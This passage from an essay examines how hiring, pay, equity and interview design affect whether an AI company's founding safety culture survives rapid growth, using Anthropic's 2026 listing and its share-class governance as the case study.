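Suppose there were only two categories, "I" words and "we" words. A newcomer's outgoing mail is 80% "I" and 20% "we", while the mail she receives is 60% "I" and 40% "we". JS is then about 0.035, and her fit, using natural logarithms, is about 3.4. If her outgoing mail shifts to 65% "I" and 35% "we", JS falls to about 0.002 and her fit rises to about 6.3. The researchers rescaled the real scores so that the average employee scored zero and one unit was one standard deviation.

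The typical newcomer began about 0.3 standard deviations below the average and had caught up by the end of the first year. Part of that rise may come from poor fits leaving, since the twelve-month average includes only people who stayed. But employees who later quit also moved closer to their colleagues at first, even when the researchers compared each person only with their own average. So at least some employees were learning.

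The firm's head of personnel said it hired carefully for cultural fit, yet its newcomers varied enormously. Employees who would stay, resign or be dismissed had statistically indistinguishable scores when they joined. Those who were later dismissed never caught up with their colleagues, while those who later resigned kept pace with the stayers until about halfway through their time at the firm, then began to sound less and less like their colleagues.

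Srivastava and colleagues concluded that the ability to adapt matters at least as much as initial fit. Newcomers who started with a poor fit but adapted quickly had a lower risk of dismissal than those who started with a good fit but adapted slowly. But this comparison favours adaptation, because it uses moderate differences in initial fit (the 25th percentile against the 75th) and extreme differences in the speed of adapting (the 5th against the 95th). Initial fit also had an effect of its own, with newcomers one standard deviation higher on it having a risk of dismissal more than 40% lower.

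Chance may also exaggerate how much people adapt. A newcomer who happens to write a few odd e-mails in her first month will get a low initial score, then seem to adapt quickly when she merely returns to her usual style. All the data also come from one company. Even so, that company tried hard to select for fit, and its newcomers still had a great deal to learn, so it is risky to assume that careful recruiting will ensure that new hires fit in before they start work.

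A more serious problem for studying dilution is that the measure compares each person with current colleagues, whose own habits may be changing. If a firm of 50 people hires 500, and the 50 gradually come to write like the 500, everyone's fit will rise while the founding style disappears. A veteran who keeps writing as she always has will seem to fit less well. Some people whose scores fell before they resigned may have been detaching themselves from the firm, as Srivastava and colleagues suspect, but in a company that is changing fast, others could have kept writing the same way while their colleagues changed.

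### Whether a diluted culture can recover

If people mostly bring their values with them, a firm where the share of staff holding the founding values has fallen to 49% can recover only by changing who works there. Suppose it replaces 13% of its staff each year and improves its recruiting so that 80% of new hires hold those values. The share would reach about 59% after three years and take more than eight years to pass 70%. If staff also learned values at the earlier rates, the share would reach about 65% after three years with the same turnover and no improvement in recruiting, but it would then level off at about 66%.

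Growth would speed up the first kind of recovery. If the firm doubled with the better recruits, it would go from 49% to 64% at once. So founders who have diluted their culture by hiring carelessly could in theory restore it by hiring well. But they would need to know how to recognise the right people, and by then many of the interviewers would themselves have been hired carelessly.

Learning is the faster remedy, but people may forget within a year what they took a year to learn. An engineer who learned caution on her first team could drop it after moving to a team that values speed. Someone who feared accidents before she heard of the firm would probably stay cautious longer, though the pressures that wear down a reviewer's judgement would affect her too. A firm that depends on learning therefore has to keep teaching, and it is most vulnerable when it is growing fastest, because its best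 teachers then have the least time.

This gives founders a reason to recruit for traits that are hard to teach and use training for the rest. A sensible person can learn a release procedure in a week. Willingness to delay a launch when everyone else in the room wants to proceed is harder to teach, and harder to restore once a firm has lost most of the people who had it.

### Conformity and conviction

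The e-mail study shows people learning to sound like their colleagues, but it acknowledges that it observed only their language, not the thinking behind it. A newcomer at a safety-minded firm may quickly learn to write that a risk "worries" her because everybody else writes that way, without actually being worried.

After three years, employees with very high cultural fit had a 48% chance of promotion to management, against about 18% for those with very low fit. Those with very low fit had a 46% chance of dismissal, four times that of people with median fit. The figures don't prove that fitting in caused either outcome, but a perceptive newcomer would have good reason to act as if it did. Cable, Gino and Staats (2013) suggest that the conflict between expressing oneself and behaving as the employer requires may be most likely when people first join. That is also when colleagues watch them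 most closely.

For much of a firm's work, conformity may be good enough. If an engineer runs every safety test because her colleagues would be shocked if she didn't, the tests still get done. So a firm with only 49% true believers might behave much better than you would expect from that figure.

Staff who conform do whatever the majority or the management currently wants. Suppose 75% of a firm's staff behave carefully, 35% because they are convinced and 40% because it is expected. If the leaders begin to praise speed, the second group may change within months, and the share who are careful could fall to 35% without anyone joining or leaving. Measuring only behaviour, or only language, beforehand would not have revealed this risk.

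To tell whether employees believe in safety or only talk about it, founders can look at choices that go against an employee's own interest and that few people see, such as an engineer reporting her own mistake when nobody would have found it. Long-serving staff may reveal more than recruits, because their colleagues already accept them, which gives them more freedom to disagree with the group. If veterans object even when objections are unwelcome, they still believe in at least some of the founding values. But if they object only after their manager has expressed doubts, the firm may have taught its people little more than how to talk about safety.

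## Whether high pay changes who applies, and whether interviews can tell

Founders who can't be sure that their own veterans mean what they say about safety will find applicants even harder to judge, because applicants have no record at the firm and may stand to earn a lot if they are hired. Recruitment can preserve a safety culture only if enough applicants share the founders' fears and interviewers can identify them, and high pay may make both less likely.

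### When a mission replaces part of the pay

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and incentives with motivated agents*, modelled employers that have a mission, meaning an aim besides profit, and workers who may or may not share it. A worker who shares the mission gains something from its success besides her pay, so the firm can pay her less.

In a stripped-down version of the idea, a worker chooses how much effort e to put into a project, and e is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort costs her e²/2. If the project succeeds, the firm earns V and pays her a bonus b, and she gets satisfaction worth m from having served the mission. Her best choice is then e = b + m. The firm expects this and picks the bonus that maximises its own expected profit, (V − b)(b + m), which gives:

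b = (V − m) ÷ 2

Suppose V is 0.8. A worker who doesn't care about the mission (m = 0) gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who values the mission at 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 60% of the time, so the firm gets more successes and pays half as much for each. But this assumes that the project's success is good for the mission. A safety reviewer may serve the mission best by stopping a project, and a bonus for success would then reward her for acting against her convictions.

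Pay also affects who wants the job. Suppose a group of engineers could all earn $300,000 a year elsewhere, and some of them would give up to $80,000 of that to work on a mission they believe in. If a firm with that mission offers $250,000, only the believers apply. If it offers $350,000, everybody does. The believers still apply at the higher salary, but they are a smaller share of the applicants, and the firm can no longer rely on low pay to screen out the others.

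How high pay affects who applies to a firm depends on what the alternatives pay. If rival AI companies also offer $350,000, an engineer who wants only money has no reason to prefer the safety-minded firm, while one who believes in its mission still does. High pay across the industry may therefore change who goes into AI more than it changes which company they choose.

### Shares attract optimists

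Young technology companies give much of their pay as equity, which appeals to some applicants more than others. Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, compared three explanations for giving options to ordinary staff. Options might make people work harder, attract people who think highly of the firm's prospects, or make it costly to leave.

They used a 2000 survey of firms that gave options to most of their employees, and worked out what would have to be true for each explanation to account for the grants that middle managers received. They rejected motivation as the explanation, because the grants exposed managers to a lot of risk but were too small to make them work much harder. Attraction explained the grants much better. A somewhat risk-averse employee who expected the shares to rise by about 25% a year would prefer the typical mix of salary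 and options to an all-cash package that cost the firm the same. A firm can therefore save money by hiring optimists, who value its options more than the market does.

The calculation shows that this much optimism would be enough to explain the grants, but it doesn't show that employees felt it. The data also come from around the peak of the dot-com boom, when many people expected technology shares to keep rising. Still, the firms that gave options widely tended to be small, with volatile share prices and often negative cash flow. People probably disagree most about the value of firms like these, which makes it more likely that some will be optimistic about them.

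Optimism about a firm's value can make employees less willing to give some of that value up. Suppose two engineers each receive shares worth $1 million. One expects the shares to rise by 25% a year and the other by 5%, so over four years the first expects hers to reach about $2.44 million and the second about $1.22 million. If the firm then considers a safety delay that would cut its eventual value by a fifth, the optimist expects to lose about $488,000, twice as much as her colleague, so accepting the delay would be a bigger sacrifice for her even if they care equally about safety.

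Someone optimistic about the shares may also have trouble believing in the danger. An applicant who expects the shares to double probably expects the next few products to work, customers to trust them and regulators to allow them. But the people most worried about a company's technology may also think its shares are underpriced, because both views can come from believing that AI will be extremely powerful. Others believe that the most careful company will win in the end. They can sincerely favor caution and expect the shares to rise, with no conflict between the two unless caution loses money. An interviewer who hears this argument hasn't learned what the applicant would do in that case.

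### Three recruitment experiments

Economists have tested, mostly in public services in poorer countries, whether better rewards put off people who want to help others. Three field experiments are especially useful because the researchers randomly varied the job advertisement.

For *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi worked with a Mexican government programme that was hiring community development agents for 167 poor and often violent municipalities. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes the design in its summary, *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. Of 106 recruitment sites, 65 advertised a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos (about $500) and 41 advertised 3,750 pesos. The 350 posts drew 2,254 applicants, who sat an exam covering intelligence, personality, integrity and motivation for public service.

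The higher wage attracted about 26% more applicants. They were on average more intelligent, had earned more in earlier jobs and scored higher on motivation for public service, so the researchers found no sign that higher pay had deterred motivated people.

Their model explains how this can happen. If motivation is unrelated to earning power, a higher wage attracts people whose motivation was too weak to make up for the low pay, and average motivation falls. But the most motivated people may also be able to earn the most elsewhere. Suppose each person's outside offer is worth twice the value she places on public service. Someone who values service at 3,000 pesos can earn 6,000 elsewhere, so she accepts a wage of 3,750 (3,750 + 3,000 = 6,750). Someone who values it at 4,500 can earn 9,000 elsewhere, so she turns down 3,750 but accepts 5,000. The higher wage therefore attracts people with stronger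 motivation.

In Uganda the result was different. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied how BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation, recruited part-time health promoters, who visit households and also sell health products. The job was the same for everyone, but monthly earnings varied widely, so BRAC could describe the pay in different ways. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, about 1,600 women saw a leaflet that promised at least $2 a month, and two other groups of about the same size saw leaflets that promised up to $9 and up to $59.

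Applications rose from about two for each vacancy in the group shown the lowest earnings to three in the group shown the highest. But women who had done volunteer health work were less likely to apply when the advertised earnings were high. In a separate experiment with 6,845 women, 40.3% of the comparison group thought the job put earning money ahead of helping the community, and the share was 6.9 percentage points higher among those who saw the highest figure. Deserranno's explanation is that the women used the pay to guess what kind of job it was, and the most socially motivated decided it wasn't for them.

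After two years, promoters who had seen the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those who had seen the lowest. They had also carried out fewer pre- and postnatal checks. J-PAL links this to their weaker social motives. Disappointment may also have contributed, since a woman who joined hoping for $59 a month was more likely to earn less than she expected.

The third experiment concerned careers rather than wages. In 2010, Zambia's government created the job of community health assistant, with two positions in each of 167 communities. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 48 districts into two groups. In one group, posters stressed the chance to rise to better-paid positions such as nurse; in the other, they stressed service to the community.

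The researchers collected data on 1,585 applicants on the day of their interviews. Those who had answered the career posters had better exam results (24.8 points against 23.3) and were more ambitious. They also scored lower on prosociality, or concern for others' welfare (2.34 against 2.51). The researchers say that career prospects attracted less prosocial applicants, but the gap in prosociality could easily be due to chance (p = 0.237).

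The researchers saw no such gap among the most able applicants in each place. A gifted person who could earn more elsewhere must have another reason to want a job in a remote village, often a wish to help. The hiring panels mostly chose the most able applicants, so the career posters brought in recruits who were more talented and about equally prosocial. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned of the same career prospects, so any later difference in their work came from who they were. Those who answered the career posters made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight young children in their areas was 25% lower.

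### Why the results differ, and how far they reach

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because the women in Uganda knew little about the job and treated the pay as a clue. An applicant who has read a company's safety research and spoken to its staff needs such clues less. But if a firm starts advertising very high pay, outsiders may still take that as a sign of its priorities, and the people it wants are the most likely to be put off.

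The number of applicants per post also matters. BRAC had only two or three for each vacancy, so its recruiters could do little about a change in who applied. In Zambia, the panels interviewed 4.7 people for each post and could undo the average effect by choosing the top candidates. A company filling a thousand posts a year may have many applicants for each, but if it needs scarce specialists, its position could be closer to BRAC's than to Zambia's.

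The researchers also measured motivation differently. Dal Bó and colleagues relied on a selection exam, and applicants for a better-paid post have more reason to look devoted to public service. More intelligent applicants may be better at guessing which answers the examiners want. Both effects could explain part of the high motivation scores at the better-paid sites. Deserranno's evidence on past volunteering is harder to explain this way, because it covers what the women did before they heard of the job.

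All three studies involved pay far below that at AI companies. The top figure in Uganda comes to about $700 a year, the Zambian starting wage of $290 a month to about $3,500, and the higher Mexican wage to about $6,000. An engineer on a hypothetical but plausible $600,000 a year would earn a hundred times the Mexican wage. How an offer compares with pay in other jobs matters more than the dollar amount. Applicants in Mexico had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last job, so one offer was 17% above that average and the other 12% below it. None of the studies compared an ordinary salary with one large enough to retire on.

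Frederico Finan, one of the researchers on the Mexican study, told Government Executive (2013) that an employer who offers a penny can be sure that whoever takes the job loves it. An offer of $100,000, he said, attracts many more applicants, including another type of person.

Very high pay also removes the reason the Zambian panels did so well. Able people had to give up better-paid work to take those jobs, so the ones who applied were prosocial. If an AI company pays its ablest recruits more than anyone else would, they give up no pay by joining, and their decision to apply is weak evidence of their motives. The company could then hire the best engineers who apply without getting the most committed ones, and would have to look for commitment separately.

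### How much an interview can tell

Many firms look for it in a culture interview, a non-technical interview meant to judge a candidate's values and fit. Like a medical test, such an interview makes two kinds of error, because it turns away some committed applicants and passes some uncommitted ones. If r is the share of applicants who are committed, t the share of those whom the interview passes, and f the share of the others whom it passes, then:

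committed share of those who pass = rt ÷ (rt + (1 − r)f)

The figures in this example are invented, since no AI company has published real ones. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 200 of them are committed. The interview passes 90% of the committed applicants (180 people) and 30% of the other 800 (240 people), so about 43% of the 420 who pass are committed. An interview that sounds quite accurate therefore passes more uncommitted people than committed ones, because four times as many uncommitted people applied.

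Now suppose coaching teaches uncommitted applicants what to say, so 60% of them pass the interview. The same 180 committed people pass, along with 480 others, and the committed share of those who pass falls to about 27%. Applicants to Anthropic can already buy coaching for its culture interview, though nobody knows how much the coaching raises the pass rate.

| Situation | Committed applicants (r) | Committed who pass (t) | Others who pass (f) | Committed share of those who pass |
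|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Coaching | 20% | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| High pay draws in more uncommitted applicants | 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Coaching and high pay | 10% | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Much stricter interview | 20% | 60% | 5% | 75% |

In these examples, coaching does about as much harm as halving the committed share of applicants. If the firm hires at random from those who pass, and newcomers make up 82% of its staff, the fall from 43% to 27% lowers the committed share of the workforce by about 13 percentage points.

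A stricter interview would help a great deal, but it conflicts with fast growth. The interview in the starting case passes 420 of every 1,000 applicants, so a firm needs about 2,400 applicants to get 1,000 recruits. The strict interview passes 160, so the firm needs 6,250. The strict interview also rejects 40% of committed applicants. Managers with unfilled jobs will be tempted to relax the interview.

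A second interview raises the committed share in the starting case from 43% to 69% if its errors are independent of the first's. But a coached answer that satisfies one interviewer will probably satisfy the next, and then the second interview adds very little. Two different tests, such as an interview and a call to a former colleague, are less likely to fail in the same way.

### Faking, and telling an employer what it wants to hear

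Applicants can fake interview answers without a coach. The psychologists Julia Levashina and Michael Campion developed a scale of faking in job interviews in 2007, and found that more than 90% of the undergraduate job candidates they studied faked to some degree. Much of this was mild, such as exaggerating a real strength, but between 28% and 75%, depending on the behaviour, did something closer to lying. Experienced engineers may fake less than undergraduates because they have more real achievements to describe, but an engineer applying for a job worth millions has more to gain from faking.

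People may also repeat an employer's language without meaning to deceive anyone. Ashraf and colleagues gave each new Zambian health worker 50 beans to divide among cards that listed possible benefits of the job. Workers recruited with career posters put 38% more weight on career prospects than those recruited with community posters. The difference had disappeared when the researchers repeated the exercise 22 months later, after everyone had learned about the career ladder in training. The workers recruited with community posters now put 27% more weight on careers than before, and 15% less on serving the community.

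The researchers used this to check that their posters had worked, and they noted that workers might have been saying what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. The result matters to a firm that hires on values because people's stated reasons for taking a job can follow what the employer last told them. An applicant who has just read a company's essays on catastrophic risk may sincerely say that she worries about catastrophe, but worry much less after a year on a sales team.

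Answers about the past are probably harder to fake than answers about values. An interviewer might ask when the applicant last delayed her own work because of a safety problem, what she gave up by doing so and who could confirm it. A coach can help her tell the story well but can't provide someone to confirm it. However, such questions favour applicants who have had jobs where they could raise objections, and a young researcher who would make an excellent critic may have no such story.

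### Signals that cost something

Economists trust an action more than a statement when the action would require too great a sacrifice from someone insincere. A job at a safety-minded company offers several chances to take such an action, but how much each action shows about a person's sincerity changes as the company's shares rise in value.

Accepting lower pay reveals less about a recruit's commitment to the mission as equity grants grow in value. An engineer who leaves a $400,000 job for a start-up that pays $250,000, and whose shares may never be worth anything, gives up $150,000 a year. She must believe in either the mission or, like Oyer and Schaefer's optimists, the shares, so even at this stage the pay cut doesn't show which. Once the company offers $1 million a year in shares that people can expect to sell, almost anyone would accept a salary $150,000 lower. The company could ask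 recruits to take half the usual grant instead, but if half still beats every other offer, the uncommitted will accept that too.

By contrast, a pledge to give away shares costs more as their price rises. Someone who pledges half of a $100,000 holding gives up $50,000, but if the shares rise a hundredfold, she gives up $5 million. A legally binding pledge therefore becomes more informative as the firm grows, at least in money terms, though someone left with $5 million may not miss the rest much. If the pledge isn't binding, a higher price mainly increases the temptation to break it, so outsiders learn more from donations people have already made.

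Even a kept pledge is evidence of generosity rather than caution. A donor who plans to use her shares to fund malaria treatment has a good reason to want them to rise. If a risky release would add $1 million to the value of those shares, she may think of the patients that money could treat. The pledge reduces her selfish interest in the release, but it can also make her feel less guilty about favouring it.

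Leaving before shares vest is the most expensive of the three signals. An engineer who resigns over safety and forfeits $2 million has shown more conviction than one who forfeits $20,000, unless she was already so rich that neither sum mattered. Her reasons still need checking, because a rival may have agreed to replace the shares she gave up. The firm also sees this evidence of her commitment only when she leaves, which is too late to help it choose its staff.

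Staying doesn't show a lack of commitment either. A safety researcher who gives up nothing by staying may still believe she can do more good inside the company than outside it. Her colleagues can't tell her apart from someone who has stopped caring and is waiting for the money.

### How unvested equity keeps people in

Oyer and Schaefer explain why a firm that wants to keep its staff might use options rather than cash. If a firm promises $100,000 in cash to everyone who stays, that may be too little in a boom, when rivals make generous offers. Share prices across an industry tend to rise in the same boom, so options initially worth $100,000 could be worth far more by then. Options therefore give staff the most reason to stay when rivals' offers are most attractive. Oyer and Schaefer estimate that options can be cheaper than constantly adjusting salaries if middle managers' market pay moves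 by $5,000 to $20,000 within a few years. Market pay for AI researchers can probably move by much more.

A firm can also grant shares every year so that leaving is always expensive. Suppose an engineer gets $400,000 of shares each year, each grant vests evenly over four years, and the share price stays the same. After a few years, she has $1 million unvested just after each new grant ($400,000 + $300,000 + $200,000 + $100,000) and $600,000 just before the next. If the share price has instead risen fivefold since the grants, she has $5 million and $3 million unvested at those times.

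This helps a founding culture by keeping early employees who might otherwise go to a competitor, and they can go on teaching newcomers. But it also keeps people who no longer fit. Those who think the firm's fears are silly will stay and attend its safety meetings, and a cautious engineer who thinks the firm has become reckless may keep quiet for fear of being dismissed and losing the same shares. OpenAI's exit agreements went further, because departing staff who later criticised the company risked losing shares they had already earned.

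Founders lose information as a result. In the Stanford study of young technology firms, more staff left when a firm changed its terms of employment, so founders could tell from turnover that something was wrong. At a company whose shares are rising fast, turnover might stay low for years while people on both sides of the argument lose faith in the company. A sharp fall in the share price would reveal more, because options are worth little once the price drops well below the exercise price, and anyone who stays then has some other reason to.

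## Anthropic: from seven founders to 5,300 employees

Anthropic's employees had about $46 billion of unvested gains on their options at the end of September 2026, based on figures VCCircle took from the company's prospectus. Low turnover is therefore weak evidence about the company's culture, since people may be staying for the money. The people it has hired are better evidence, as is what its leaders and staff did when it looked like they would lose a lot by being cautious.

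Dario Amodei, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left with six colleagues in 2020 over disagreements about AI safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). His sister Daniela had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. The seven founded Anthropic early the next year as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, gives the purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

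Anthropic's founding team offers nearly ideal conditions for imprinting. The founders shared a reason for leaving their old employer, and all seven were still together five years later, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. By contrast, more than a quarter of the 50 listed firms that Kaplan and colleagues followed had replaced their chief executive between the business plan and the listing.

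The workforce has changed far more than the leadership. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to Weinberg's New York Times report on the listing, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. That is a net gain of more than 200 people a month, or about 170% growth a year. At that pace, hiring would have more than four times the weight of learning, using the invented rates of learning and forgetting from the earlier example of a growing firm.

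The kind of person Anthropic hires has changed too. Christopher Kirchhoff, a former Pentagon official who spent three months at the company in 2024, told Weinberg about a lunchroom of "bookish" young technologists. Anthropic has since looked for people with more typical technology backgrounds and business ambitions, and it plans to hire more sales staff. In October 2025 Rahul Patil, from the payments company Stripe, replaced Sam McCandlish, a founder, as chief technology officer. The appointment fits Schein's account of professional managers arriving, though Patil and McCandlish both reported to Daniela Amodei, so a founder still had final authority.

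### Choosing people who could accept a loss

Amodei told investors in November 2026 that Anthropic had been "very disciplined" about turning down talented people who did not fit its culture. Earlier that year, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spends a third to 40% of his time on that culture, which includes addressing the whole company every two weeks. A talk can reach 5,300 people as easily as 50, so it suits a firm where newcomers seldom meet a founder. But it is probably more effective at teaching employees the founders' views than at persuading them to agree.

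The main filter is the culture interview. Axios' *Scoop*, a report on the company's hiring, says every candidate has one with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script. That may be why other applicants remember a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue.

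Accounts differ on when Anthropic began asking the question. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind, a website where staff write anonymously about their employers, show that candidates were asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one". All of them could be right if the interview is old and the question is newer. In that case, the company began asking candidates about a worthless share price at roughly the time its shares became very valuable, and many of the first 940 employees never had to answer.

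Candidates who prepare now know which answer the company hopes for, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly answered that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like it. If interviewers mark such answers down, the company may reject candid people and hire flatterers, which would hurt a firm that needs staff to report unwelcome test results. A good interviewer would care more about the applicant's reasons. Candidates must also describe how they handled a moral quandary, which is harder to fake.

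Anthropic does not negotiate pay. This may put off candidates who enjoy bargaining, and it stops people from earning more than colleagues in the same job by bargaining harder. But the company also loses a clue about candidates, because it can't see how hard they would have pushed for more money.

Amodei seems unsure that the filter works. He has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source Axios describes as familiar with the matter. The remark is second-hand, and he may be nostalgic about the first few hundred people he hired, but he has seen more of the recruits than any outside critic.

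### Who had stayed by 2025

In a May 2025 report, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data such as online profiles, compared retention at the large AI laboratories. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, against 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic was losing about 11% of them a year and OpenAI about 18%. The average in the Stanford study of young technology firms was 13%.

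Anthropic's retention is much better than OpenAI's, which fits the idea that a firm with a clear purpose keeps the people it selects. But DeepMind, which is part of Google, kept its researchers almost as well, so a firm evidently doesn't need founders who left another company over safety to retain researchers.

The dates matter more, because a two-year retention figure published in May 2025 can describe only people who joined by about May 2023. It excludes the thousands who arrived after 2024. Online profiles also show when people leave but rarely why, and even if retention is high, the fifth who left could be the people who did most to sustain the safety culture.

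Money may also have already been keeping staff at Anthropic. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 the company offered to buy back shares from current and former staff with at least two years' service. They could sell up to 20% of their holdings, with a limit of $2 million each. Anyone who expected such an offer had a reason to stay for two years, whatever they thought about safety.

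### A listing that favoured the early

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83 that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. They closed the next day at $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

At the end of September, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The average exercise price was $2.91, compared with $1.30 for options granted in 2024 and 52 cents for those outstanding at the end of 2023. Weinberg reports that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have, on average, about $66 million of stock once it vested.

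The prospectus does not show how the gains are divided among individuals, and outside estimates rely on guesses about who joined when and who sold shares. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million each. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Reuters could not verify either number. If Sacra is roughly right, up to half the workforce could afford to resign on principle, and most of the rest could not.

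Employees who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Someone with $20 million of shares could therefore sell up to $2 million immediately and up to $7 million later. Bernstein found that skilled inventors tended to leave after their companies went public. These limits would delay some of those departures but not prevent them.

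Newcomers may well care less about the mission, but early employees have far more money at stake in each release, which complicates Amodei's worry. If a safety delay cut the share price by 10%, the employee with $66 million of stock would lose $6.6 million, while one who arrived just before the listing and received $1 million of shares at the offer price would lose $100,000. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told VCCircle that an early employee in a very junior role should do better than someone who joined in a very senior one right before the listing.

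Early joiners took more of a risk. Anthropic had sales of about $41 million in 2023, and an outsider who joined in 2024 had little basis for predicting what the shares would be worth. Joining then is therefore better evidence of conviction than joining in 2026, though early joiners may have believed in the shares as much as the mission.

Nobody has more at stake than the founders. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of those shares. The same 10% fall in the share price would cost a founder about $2 billion on paper, but only $400 million of that would come from what the founder plans to keep. The pledge reduces the selfish reason to hurry by four-fifths but leaves the charitable reason in place, as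 does the Public Benefit Fund, to which Anthropic gave about 5% of its shares, worth some $70 billion.

The pledge covers only the founders, so it doesn't include Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer. He received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 each, which were worth roughly $1 billion at the listing. The founders have encouraged employees to pledge shares to charity too, and the company matches what they give, but pledging is optional.

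### Votes meant to outlast the investors

A firm that has just sold shares to the public normally has to answer to the people who bought them. Anthropic's founders tried to prevent this by splitting its shares into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
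| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F is a single share whose voting weight adjusts so that issuing more stock never dilutes it. The founders decide by majority how to cast its vote, so four of them can settle most questions that go to shareholders. If they can't reach a majority, the vote generally follows the split among Class A holders. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom many call a co-founder, has no part in deciding the Class F vote.

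A founder could give away nearly all of their ordinary shares and still have an equal say over Class F, so the 80% pledge costs the founders money without reducing their control. People who trust the founders can see this as a clever way to remove part of their financial interest and leave them in charge, while those who don't can object that no sale or donation will reduce the founders' control.

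Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, says the process of ending the arrangement starts once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days. The share disappears after a further 450 days, about a year and a half in all. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, based on the October filing, put the delay at about three years. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that after the share disappears, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace it in one vote.

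### The Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect the company's purpose if the founders' judgement fails or once they are gone. It elects four of the seven directors through its single Class T share, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. The founders control the general vote, which elects the other three. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and no authority over its daily management or strategy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justifies the Trust on the grounds that it can ensure leaders have an incentive to evaluate new models for catastrophic risks, instead of putting first place in the market above everything else.

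Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote and must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, of appointments. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. This is Schneider's cycle on a very small scale, and nobody outside can correct the trustees if their priorities drift.

When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems a fair description of the trustees' careers, but it may underrate them, since people used to judging risk in medicine or banking might be harder to reassure than enthusiasts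 for the technology.

Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, and counts three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One arrangement failed spectacularly, and another, OpenAI's, has already broken down once. The third is Anthropic's. The two bad outcomes are a warning, but three cases are too few to establish a failure rate.

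### What employees can vote on

Class E is the most unusual part of the structure because it gives a formal role to a workforce that changes every month. The prospectus limits Class E to "certain limited matters", which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as "specified protections". Employees do not use Class E to elect directors in the ordinary way or to approve model releases.

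Mowshowitz's reading best indicates what the Class E vote is for. He says that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, Class E votes count on proposals to change the Trust's powers, and the founders could not make such a change alone. The employees would then be a check on both the founders and the Trust. They could refuse to help the founders weaken a Trust that was doing its job, or help them overrule one that had strayed from its purpose.

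How well that works depends on who the employees are at the time. If everyone had an equal vote, people who joined after 2024 would already hold at least 82% of the votes. If votes followed shareholdings, early staff would have more say, but their wealth would also have more influence on the result. The trustees are meant to be disinterested, but employees voting under either system would not be, since most have options whose value a cautious board could reduce. The founders also influence who gets a vote, because they run the company that does the hiring.

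The safeguard therefore depends partly on the culture interview. The structure was designed to preserve the founders' intent if people changed, but it has given some of its power to those same people. This could still be wise, because a founder who wanted to abandon safety would have to persuade a few thousand employees, many of whom said in an interview that they would accept worthless shares for the sake of safety. Saying so in an interview is much easier than voting that way with $66 million at stake, but the question would at least be public.

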